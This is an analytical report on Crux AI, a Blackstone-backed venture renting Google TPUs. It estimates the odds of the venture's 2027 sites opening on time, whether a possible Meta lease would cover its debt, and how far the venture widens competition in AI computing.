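With fourteen sites, a freeze would leave only the seven outside Texas, with a 23% chance that at least five would be on time. Without a freeze, the company's chance of success would be 99%. Weighting the two cases by their likelihood gives an overall chance of 74%.

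| Number of sites | Chance of 500 megawatts if sites are independent | Chance if half are in Texas and may freeze together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 60% |
| 14 | 91% | 74% |

Four extra sites add 29 percentage points in the first case and only 14 in the second. A company in this position should look for its next site in another state, even if Texas has cheaper land or power.

Texas is hard to avoid, however. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the August pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). It estimated the affected load at 49.8 gigawatts and the possible cost to projects at up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Other states also have restrictions. New York stopped approving new hyperscale data centers in July, and Mesa reports that voters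 in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers in November, favoring restrictions or opposing development in 40 of them.

Spreading sites across the country does not protect the venture against a late shipment of TPUs, since all the chips come from Google. A shortage of transformers or electricians would also affect many sites at once.

The 29 potential sites may not yield the five Crux AI needs, because a potential site may have no power agreement, equipment or building. Five would be almost certain if each site had an independent 50% chance, but the 50% figure refers to projects with delivery dates. Judging Crux AI's chances requires the number of sites under construction by the end of 2026, which the company hasn't published.

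The example's other simplifications could overstate or understate the company's chances. Fewer, larger sites would spread the risk less. If Crux AI had only two 250-megawatt sites and needed both, its chance of success would be 25%. However, a site planned for June 2027 that opened in October would be late but still count toward the company's target.

### Whether the delay figures exaggerate the problem

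JPMorgan found in May that construction had yet to begin on more than 60% of the capacity the industry planned to complete in 2027, according to Bloomberg. Some of those projects could still have been on schedule. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a project due at the end of 2027 didn't need to start until the second half of 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis criticize such counts more broadly. They dispute the widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled, which goes back to Sightline's estimate that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected were under construction. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They also argue that the figures for planned capacity include many projects that were announced without financing, equipment or a grid agreement and were never likely to open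 in 2026. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for leased data centers by less than 5%.

SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in discrediting the others, but its evidence from satellite images and local filings is better than a count of press releases. Its criticism probably also applies to part of JPMorgan's 60%, because announcements for 2027 also include speculative projects.

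One part of its case has weakened since June, when Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they mostly affected places with almost no data centers, such as Maine, where developers had planned less than 5 megawatts. Texas imposed its freeze less than two months later. In September, Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Such pauses still do the most harm to early projects, but they now cover places where developers want to build.

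Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the industry, Crux AI may do worse than average. The abundance SemiAnalysis describes is in early-stage projects, which can't be ready in 2027. Better-prepared sites are much scarcer, and larger companies have been competing for them for years. Blackstone's data center company, QTS, could help because it has experience finishing buildings and might have space to offer.

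The 50% estimate is also more pessimistic than Sightline's record of recent projects, in which a little over a quarter of the 110 data centers due in 2025 were late. Executives choosing sites for Crux AI know more about those sites than an industry survey can show, but Bloomberg's sources didn't explain how they arrived at 50%.

### What would count as online

Blackstone promised to bring capacity "online" in 2027 without defining the word. It could mean that the power is available, that the chips are installed and working, or that customers are using them. If a site had power in June, working chips in September and its first customer in December, the company could reasonably claim any of the three dates, though its choice wouldn't change the interest it owed on the chips.

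The fairest test of the 500-megawatt target is how much capacity has working chips ready to rent, because Crux AI sells computing and customers can't use a building that has power but no chips. Finding those customers is a separate task, and the banks will care more about that than about how a press release is worded.

Outsiders can follow each stage through different evidence:

| Stage | Public signs | What could still be missing |
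|---|---|---|
| Approved site | County votes, air permits, stormwater permits for construction | Financing, equipment, a power supply |
| Power available | Utility and grid filings, federal pipeline filings, a finished substation in satellite images | Chips and cooling |
| Chips ready to rent | Chillers on the roofs, Alphabet's reported sales to Crux AI, an opening announcement that gives the megawatts | Customers |
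| Customers using them | Customers' own announcements, rental revenue | Later buildings at the same site |

Reported sales to Crux AI would be good evidence that Google had delivered the chips, but the chips could still be in storage. A company may also announce an opening when its first building is ready but most of the site is unfinished. Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December.

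Google's campus near Amarillo, the Goodnight site that Epoch AI had only tentatively linked to Google, shows why several kinds of filings are necessary. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) reports plans for six buildings with about 1 gigawatt of computing load, but approval for only 525 megawatts from the grid. Google could run much of the rest on a proposed 933-megawatt gas plant, which still had permit and water problems in September. Counting the buildings from above would therefore overestimate how much computing the site could run.

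When a building is close to completion, its chillers are among the most useful signs of progress. These large cooling units usually stand on the roof, where they are visible in satellite images, and the computers can't run for long without cooling. The data center company Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, including capacity in Denton, Texas. SemiAnalysis saw several buildings there without chillers in an image from October 29 and concluded that Core Scientific would miss the date. If the roofs of Crux AI's buildings are still bare in November 2027, its first 500 megawatts will almost certainly be late.

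## Signing customers and covering the debt

Meta will probably be Crux AI's first large customer. On December 2, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the terms could still change, and neither company had announced a signed lease by December 5. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment, according to Faisal.

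### What Meta is negotiating

Two accounts of Bloomberg's report differ slightly on the length of the lease. Faisal gives five years for the Crux AI deal. *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, mentions a five-year TPU lease in its paragraph on a separate deal that Meta is close to making with Google Cloud. Five years is still the best assumption for Crux AI, but it is less certain than the 375 megawatts.

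Meta already has a multibillion-dollar agreement from April to use TPUs through Google Cloud, so it doesn't need Crux AI for access to them. It also signed a six-year cloud contract with Google in August 2025, worth more than $10 billion. Meta probably wants more TPUs, sooner, than Google Cloud alone will supply, and renting is faster than building every data center itself.

Meta has other suppliers. In June it signed for about 1.6 gigawatts from Crusoe at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*), more than four times what it would rent from Crux AI. If the talks failed, Meta would lose a small part of its planned capacity, while Crux AI would lose the customer for three-quarters of its first 500 megawatts. Meta can use this to bargain for a lower rent, although the shortage of computing capacity limits its leverage.

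### Whether the rent would cover the loan

"Tens of billions" could mean almost anything from $20 billion up. The calculations here use assumed totals of $20 billion, $30 billion and $40 billion, which are not reported terms. Spread evenly over five years, these come to $4 billion, $6 billion and $8 billion a year.

A $22 billion loan at an assumed 7%, repaid in five equal annual payments, costs about $5.4 billion a year. Meta's three-quarters share of the capacity corresponds to about $4 billion of that, or $20 billion over the five years. A $20 billion lease would therefore only just cover Meta's share of the debt, leaving nothing for electricity, buildings or staff.

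Those running costs are also unpublished, so they have to be estimated from assumptions. Electricity for 375 megawatts running all year would cost $230 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Rent for the building, at $150 per kilowatt a month, would cost $675 million a year. Adding $100 million for staff, repairs and software gives a total of about $1 billion a year.

The table gives the debt service coverage ratio in each case. Below 1.0, the rent doesn't cover the debt payments.

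| Assumed value of the lease | Rent per year | Left after running costs | Coverage if the loan is fully repaid in five years | Coverage if half the loan is left to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| $40 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion | 1.74 | 2.70 |

With full repayment, the lease would have to be worth about $25 billion to break even and $31 billion to reach a coverage ratio of 1.3. Even the $20 billion lease looks adequate if half the loan is left to the end, but Meta's share of that final payment would be about $8 billion, due when the lease had ended and the chips were five years old.

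The rent affects the owners' return far more than it affects the lenders' safety. Three-quarters of Blackstone's equity is $3.75 billion. If the lease is $30 billion and the loan is fully repaid, the owners would receive a little under $1 billion a year on that money, a return of about 9%, plus the chips' value at the end. The return would rise to about 74% with a $40 billion lease, but with a $20 billion lease the owners would have to add about $1 billion a year to keep the loan out of default. Anthropic offered Blackstone more than 10% for less risk, so Blackstone should want well over $30 billion from Meta, unless it expects the used chips to be valuable.

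These calculations assume that the loan pays for exactly 500 megawatts, which may be wrong. Chang described a $60 billion package for Anthropic covering about 1.5 gigawatts, which works out at $40 million per megawatt. At that price, Crux AI's $22 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity would equip 675 megawatts. Only about $16 billion of the debt would be for the first 500 megawatts. Meta's share of the annual payments would fall from $4 billion to $3 billion, and the break-even value of the lease to about $20 billion. Crux AI would still owe the rest of the debt, but it would have another 175 megawatts to rent out.

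### Fixed rent or payment by use

Large computing contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes a fixed rent whether or not it uses the chips. The alternative is to charge by the hour, as general-purpose clouds do for small customers.

A customer that reserved 100 megawatts at $16 million per megawatt a year, the rate implied by a $30 billion Meta lease, would owe $1.6 billion a year even if half the chips sat idle. If the customer paid the same rate only for what it used, Crux AI would collect $800 million, but its payments to its banks would not change. Sellers therefore charge more for hourly use. At a price 50% higher, hourly rental earns more than the fixed contract if customers use the chips more than two-thirds of the time.

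Lenders generally give little weight to income that a customer can stop at will, so they prefer fixed rent even when hourly rental might earn more. A fixed contract also suits a company like Meta, which can move work between its own projects to keep the chips busy. A start-up that trains one model and can't afford to train another for months is better off paying the higher hourly price. A common compromise is a minimum payment with an hourly charge above it, and lenders then count the minimum as income available to repay the debt.

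### Five years or less

A shorter lease would leave Crux AI exposed to the rental market while it still had debt. If Meta signed for three years at $6 billion a year, Crux AI would need about $5 billion a year from those chips in years four and five to pay its running costs and finish repaying the loan. The rent could fall by only 16% before Crux AI could no longer cover those payments. If customers could switch freely, Google's claims for its current chips would imply much larger rent cuts for the previous generation.

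Meta faces the opposite risk. In the fifth year it would still be paying the original rent for chips that Google might have replaced several times. In return, Meta can ask for a lower price, the right to exchange some of its capacity for newer chips, or the right to sublet. Crux AI has good reason to resist subletting, since Meta has been considering its own cloud business and could offer the same TPUs to the smaller customers that Crux AI wants.

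A buyer might accept a long commitment because short-term computing contracts can be expensive. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on such contracts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing.

### Who pays if the site is late

Neither the draft lease nor Crux AI's agreements with its landlords are public, so their terms on delays are unknown. Those terms matter a great deal because Crux AI has already had trouble with several sites.

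Rent is $6 billion a year, so each month of delay holds back $500 million. Crux AI collects that money later if the five years begin when the chips are ready, but loses it if the lease has a fixed end date. In both cases interest continues, at about $96 million a month on Meta's share of a fully drawn loan.

A customer typically asks for three protections: no rent before delivery, a credit or penalty for each week of delay, and the right to cancel after a final deadline. Lenders worry most about cancellation. While chips are scarce, Meta would probably wait for a late site because the capacity would be hard to replace. But if rents had fallen, it could cancel and sign a cheaper lease elsewhere, leaving the lenders without a tenant. They would therefore want a final deadline many months after the planned opening.

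Crux AI can try to pass the cost of a delay on to whoever caused it. A landlord that finishes a building late might waive the rent, saving Crux AI about $56 million a month on the assumptions above, but few developers would agree to pay the $500 million a month that Crux AI couldn't collect. Google could afford to compensate the company for late chips, but as a minority owner it would already bear part of the venture's loss, so it has less reason to offer more.

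If the contracts don't cover the gap, Blackstone's funds pay first and the banks after them.

### One tenant for three-quarters of the capacity

An investor in shares would usually see such dependence on one tenant as a weakness, but a lender may not.

Suppose Meta has a 1% chance of failing to pay during the lease. Suppose Crux AI could instead rent 25 megawatts each to 15 start-ups, for the same total rent of $6 billion a year, and each start-up has a 20% chance of failing. Crux AI needs about 84% of that rent to cover its running costs and debt payments, so at least 13 of the 15 must keep paying. If the start-ups fail independently, the chance of that is 40%, compared with a 99% chance that Meta keeps paying. Crux AI could improve the start-ups' odds by finding new tenants for some of the empty capacity, but AI start-ups are likely to fail together in a slump, when new tenants are scarce.

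If Meta itself guarantees the rent, a lease with Meta could let Crux AI borrow against Meta's credit, as CoreWeave did in March, without a promise from Google. A lease signed by a Meta subsidiary without that guarantee would be worth much less to the banks.

The company asked for a larger loan days before the news of the Meta talks, and 财联社 reports that it cited higher-than-expected demand. The timing of the talks also suits the company, because a signed lease would give its banks better evidence of demand than any forecast.

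Crux AI's reliance on Meta becomes a bigger problem when the lease ends, because it would have to find tenants for 375 megawatts of old TPUs all at once. Meta would be the obvious candidate and could demand a steep discount. Staggering the end dates, so that a quarter of the capacity came up for renewal each year from the third year, would weaken Meta's bargaining position but give the banks less protection. Growth would help more, since Meta's share of the total would fall from 75% to about 54% if the $29 billion loan pays for about 200 more megawatts, as Google's contract price suggests.

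The lease is also hard to reconcile with Blackstone's promise of "another option" for TPU customers, because three-quarters of the venture's capacity would go to a company that already rents TPUs from Google Cloud and is about to rent more.

At 2 kilowatts per TPU, the remaining 125 megawatts could power about 62,500 chips, enough for 60 companies renting 1,000 each. Companies renting at that scale have few alternatives to Google Cloud for TPUs, although Oracle plans to rent them out too. The Information reported that CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda were reluctant to offer them. Google had explored placing TPUs with CoreWeave and Crusoe in 2025, but those talks largely failed. It then worked with the start-up Fluidstack to deliver TPUs to Anthropic, another very large customer.

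Whether small customers get any of the 125 megawatts may depend on how much Meta pays. If the lease is worth about $33 billion, Meta's rent alone would cover the payments on the whole $22 billion loan, its own running costs and the rent on the unused buildings. Crux AI could then afford to sell the rest by the hour. If the lease is worth $25 billion, the banks will probably press for a second large tenant on a long contract, and another AI lab could take all the remaining capacity.

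### How long the demand might last

Demand looks very strong for 2027. Faisal reports that CoreWeave has largely sold its capacity through the end of that year. Google has been rationing Meta's access to Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*. But a five-year lease that starts in late 2027 runs until late 2032, and today's shortage is weak evidence about rents five or six years from now.

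Part of the shortage comes from construction delays at US data centers, which send customers to neoclouds until the buildings open. Nebius alone expects to add a gigawatt a year. If many delayed projects also open in 2028 and 2029, rents could fall even while demand keeps growing.

Meta's executives have considered renting out computing capacity if the company ends up with more than it needs. When those plans became known earlier in 2026, investors worried that the industry had overbuilt. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that there was a surplus and said demand was so high that renting out capacity was more profitable. 财联社 treats the two new leases as proof that the shortage continues. The leases are consistent with a shortage, but Meta may also be renting partly to resell.

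Reselling computing capacity would make total demand look larger than it is. Anthropic was in very preliminary talks to lease about $10 billion of computing from Meta, The Next Web reported. If Meta rented TPUs from Crux AI and subleased them to Anthropic, the same chips would appear in both companies' spending commitments, though only Anthropic would be using them.

Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These are the best single sign that an AI developer expects to need far more capacity, because the company has bound itself to pay. Its ability to pay is less certain. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current level. Anthropic is counting on growth. Its third-quarter revenue was up from $1.4 billion a year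 earlier, but growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

Recent rents are high. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 data center, and Google was renting GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. At $16 million per megawatt, $15 billion a year would rent about 940 megawatts from Crux AI. Most estimates put Colossus 1 at around 300 megawatts. If the payment covers only that site, Anthropic is paying roughly three times the rate implied by a $30 billion Meta lease. Anthropic was renting chips that already worked, during a severe shortage, so its rate is close to the most that anyone would pay and a poor guide to what a new tenant would offer Crux AI in 2032.

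The falling cost of AI could raise or lower rents. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of a task falls 13-fold, customers spend the same amount if they run 13 times as many tasks, 38% less if they run 8 times as many, and 54% more if they run 20 times as many. Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year when prices for a given performance were falling quickly, so growth in use has so far more than made up for lower prices. Some of the revenue growth came from customers moving to better, more expensive models instead of buying the same performance for less.

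The source of the savings matters as much to Crux AI as their size. Better software often runs on existing chips, so an old TPU can complete more tasks in an hour and earn the same rent even if the price per task falls. If most of the savings up to 2032 instead come from new chips, which benefit only their owners, tenants will want to pay much less for the TPUs that Crux AI is buying now.

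## Judging the effect on competition and control of AI computing

By the end of 2027, customers should have four ways to get TPUs. As of December 2026, they can only rent them from Google Cloud or buy whole systems to install in their own data centers. Crux AI and the cloud company Oracle both plan to start renting out TPUs in 2027.

### Four ways to get TPUs

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who sets the price |
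|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google |
| Direct sale | The customer, or a financing company that leases them to it | The customer, or an operator it hires | Google or Broadcom, as the seller |
| Crux AI, from 2027 | Crux AI, with its banks holding a claim on them | Crux AI | Crux AI, after paying Google's price for the chips |
| Oracle's cloud, from 2027 | Oracle | Oracle | Probably Oracle, after paying Google's price for the chips |

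Selling TPUs directly suits only very large customers. Alphabet's second-quarter filing describes a limited number of agreements for specialized, large-scale work, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Some buyers deal with Broadcom instead of Google, as Anthropic does for the TPUs that Apollo and Blackstone are financing.

Oracle (2026) announced its agreement with Google on October 27. It will be the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer TPUs. According to Parekh, The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips for use by large customers the two companies share. Parekh identifies the chips as the 8t and 8i models. According to *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026), the TPUs will exchange data with one another over Google's own links and optical switches, while Oracle's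 network will connect them to the rest of the data center. Neither company has disclosed the capacity, so Oracle's TPU business could be larger or smaller than Crux AI's.

In an interview in New York on December 1, Vahdat said that Google would not be the only distributor of its TPUs and expected to sign more partners to sell them, according to 财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026).

### How much Google sells to outsiders

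Alphabet doesn't report TPU revenue separately. Google Cloud's revenue includes TPU rentals and, more recently, sales of whole TPU systems. That revenue reached $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, while Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth but gave no figure (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026).

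The growth rates allow a rough estimate of revenue from the TPU systems. Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter, when it had only just begun to record revenue from these sales. At that rate, third-quarter revenue would have risen from $15.16 billion a year earlier to $27.6 billion. The other $3.1 billion of actual revenue, about a tenth of the total, may be roughly what the TPU systems brought in. But Kurian also said that growth was very strong without them. If the rest of the business grew 90%, the TPU systems would have brought in only $1.9 billion.

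At $3.1 billion a quarter, Google would need about 16 months to sell the $16.8 billion worth that Crux AI has agreed to buy. That makes Crux AI an important customer, though far from the largest. According to Parekh, Anthropic's stock market filing lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud. Part of the Google Cloud commitments is for TPUs, but the amount is not stated. Anthropic also estimates it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031.

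### How large 500 megawatts is

Crux AI's first stage would make it a large neocloud, but not one of the leaders. At the end of September 2025, CoreWeave reported about 590 megawatts of power in use and 2.9 gigawatts under contract. Crux AI's 500 megawatts would have been about 85% of what CoreWeave was using and 17% of what it had contracted. CoreWeave has kept expanding, so those shares will be lower by the time Crux AI opens. Nebius expects to add the equivalent of Crux AI's first stage every six months.

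Crux AI is small next to Google. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that TPUs provided about three-quarters of Google's share. Google has expanded quickly since then, so investment is a better guide to how the two will compare in 2027. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Even if it spent only $200 billion again in 2027, Crux AI's reported $25 billion would equal about 6% of Alphabet's two-year total.

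That percentage could be too low or too high. Alphabet also spends money on offices, land and ordinary servers, which makes Crux AI look smaller than it is. But Google gets its TPUs at cost, so it gets more computing per dollar than Crux AI does.

Crux AI will also complicate the statistics on who controls AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Crux AI's chips would presumably count toward everyone else's share, because Blackstone holds the majority stake. But if Meta signs its lease, it will use three-quarters of the first 500 megawatts, so ownership would look more widely spread even though one of the five companies was using most of the computing.

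### The case that Crux AI widens choice

Customers have few alternatives to Nvidia. It supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain. Epoch AI's figures imply a lower share. If Google holds 25% of the world's AI computing power and three-quarters of that is TPUs, its TPUs account for about 19% of the total, leaving at most 81% for Nvidia. The two sources probably measure different things, such as sales revenue and computing power.

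Most of that 19% has been little use to customers looking for an alternative, because Google uses so many of its TPUs itself. But the chips in Crux AI data centers will be available for customers to rent.

TPUs may already have helped one large buyer, OpenAI, bargain with Nvidia. OpenAI started renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025. Nvidia then made a new deal with OpenAI, which said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Parekh presents Nvidia's deal as a response to the TPU rental. The timing fits that account but doesn't prove it, since Nvidia had plenty of other reasons to want OpenAI's business. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was planning to buy TPUs after all, and OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead the optimization of its models for them.

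A buyer can get better terms from Nvidia by threatening to switch to TPUs, even if it never does. The threat works only if enough TPUs are available, and they are scarce. In October Pichai said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity from Google for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, and Pichai said today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024. Crux AI might have room for a few of the customers Google can't serve, though only 125 megawatts would be left after Meta's lease.

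Supporters can also point out that Blackstone's funds and the banks are paying for the expansion, so it doesn't have to compete with Google's other projects for cash. How much computing this adds depends on what is scarce. Money can pay for buildings and power plants that nobody would otherwise have built, but in the short run it does much less to relieve a shortage of chips. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. If those factories are full, a TPU made for Crux AI takes the place of another TPU or a competitor's chip, so customers would have more sellers to choose from but no more computing in total.

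A company training a rival to Gemini may not want Google to run the machines or know how much computing it uses. As a separate seller, Crux AI could also offer such a company some distance from Google, provided that Google's directors and support engineers can't see customers' plans.

### The case that Google keeps control

All four routes depend on Google, which designs the chips with Broadcom's help and provides the software. In October Kurian stressed that a TPU system includes compilers, system software and optical networking as well as chips. A buyer therefore can't replace Google with another supplier and keep the rest of the system.

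Counting sellers can overstate competition, as a standard measure of concentration shows. Competition authorities square each seller's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose that in late 2027 Google Cloud rents out 2 gigawatts of TPUs, and Crux AI and Oracle rent out 500 megawatts each. TPU rental would score 5,000, half the score of a monopoly. TPU supply would still score 10,000, because all three would depend on Google for their chips. An authority might decide that TPUs and GPUs belong to the same market, in which case Google's share would be much smaller and Nvidia would be the bigger concern.

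*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on AI and human rights in the European Union, makes a similar argument about AI models. Several models may look like competing products but depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. According to the paper, a company that controls several layers of the technology can offer a more coherent service at lower cost, but its customers may then find it hard to leave.

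Crux AI can decide what to charge, but its control over price is also limited because it couldn't cut rents very far unless Google cut the price of the chips. If Meta's lease were worth $30 billion, Crux AI would collect $80 million per megawatt over five years. Google would get $33.6 million of that, or 42%, for the hardware, based on the price implied by its contract. Much of the rest would go to interest, electricity and buildings.

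Google's AI research is a bigger threat to Crux AI's supply than the possibility that Google favors its own cloud, because research gets TPUs first. In July, Pichai said that Google Cloud was using its TPUs and GPUs mainly to run Google's own models for customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He said that for customers who wanted the chips themselves, Google was increasingly looking to put TPUs in their data centers or in other companies', and he gave the Blackstone project as an example.

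Google Cloud has less reason to undermine Crux AI than an ordinary competitor would, because Google wants to send some of its customers there. But this also weakens the claim that Crux AI widens choice, because a customer that rents from Crux AI when Google Cloud has no spare chips still has only one seller.

Google is willing to lose sales to protect its research. In October, Pichai described giving DeepMind first claim on computing capacity as "forgoing short-term revenues". The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that Vahdat, in his December interview, denied that Google had fallen behind its competitors because it sold TPUs to outsiders. If Gemini did badly, Google's managers would come under more pressure to keep chips for DeepMind, and Crux AI might be among the first to face a shortage.

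Signing more distributors would let Google reach more customers without depending on any one distributor. If Crux AI refused to pay more for its next chips, Google could sell them to Oracle instead. Customers would benefit if the distributors competed on price, but the distributors would bear most of the cost, since they would all be paying Google for the same product.

### What would decide between the two cases

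The most important question is who gets TPUs when there aren't enough. A promise to treat Crux AI as well as Google Cloud may not protect it, because Google Cloud ranks behind DeepMind. Suppose Google planned to make 100 racks of TPUs, with 40 for DeepMind, 40 for Google Cloud and 20 for Crux AI, but could make only 70. If DeepMind still took its 40, the other two would have to share 30 instead of 60. Google would have kept its promise, but a 30% shortage would have halved Crux AI's supply. Crux AI needs a guarantee of fixed quantities and dates that also binds Google's research teams. Whether the $16.8 billion contract includes one isn't public.

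The best evidence of price competition would be Crux AI charging less than Google Cloud for the same chip and contract length. Meta could provide the first comparison, since it is negotiating with both, but companies rarely disclose the prices of such large leases, so outsiders will probably have to wait until Crux AI publishes hourly prices for smaller customers. If those prices rise and fall with Google Cloud's, Crux AI may have little freedom to set its own, although two companies with similar costs could also charge about the same.

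Oracle also plans to offer accelerators from the start-up Cerebras and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, according to Deutscher. If Google raised its prices, Oracle could spend more of its next budget on those chips. Crux AI would have the same leverage only if its agreement with Google allowed it to buy from others. This would matter mainly for the planned expansion to 2 gigawatts, because the first 500 megawatts are for TPUs. A right to buy Nvidia's chips could strengthen Crux AI's position in negotiations even if it never used that right. So if Crux AI installed only TPUs, that wouldn't necessarily mean its agreement required it to.

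On the public evidence, the venture widens customers' choice of cloud provider more than their choice of technology. It gives a few large customers a better alternative to Nvidia, and perhaps an earlier start than Google Cloud could offer. So far it does little to make TPU users less dependent on Google. That judgment would change if the supply contract turned out to require Google to deliver chips even in a shortage and to let Crux AI buy other chips.

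### What regulators and scholars have said

No competition authority or lawmaker appears to have commented publicly on Crux AI. US authorities may still have examined it, because companies must notify them of many large joint ventures before completing them, and those filings are confidential.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on similar deals between cloud companies and AI developers, including Google's partnership with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing, make it harder for the developers to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. All three concerns could apply to Crux AI's customers, but the harm would be less direct because Google's partner in this venture distributes computing rather than developing AI.

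*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* cites a 2024 European Commission analysis that identified access to key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as possible sources of market power in generative AI. Crux AI involves all four, as a partnership that distributes a scarce input through a cloud service. The paper argues that regulators should look at the whole network of dependencies between chips, cloud contracts and software tools rather than a single market for AI models.

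Plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit accuse Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Morales, 2026). That lawsuit is not about Crux AI. A case about Crux AI would depend on the supply agreement and on how Google divides its chips, and an authority could demand information on both.
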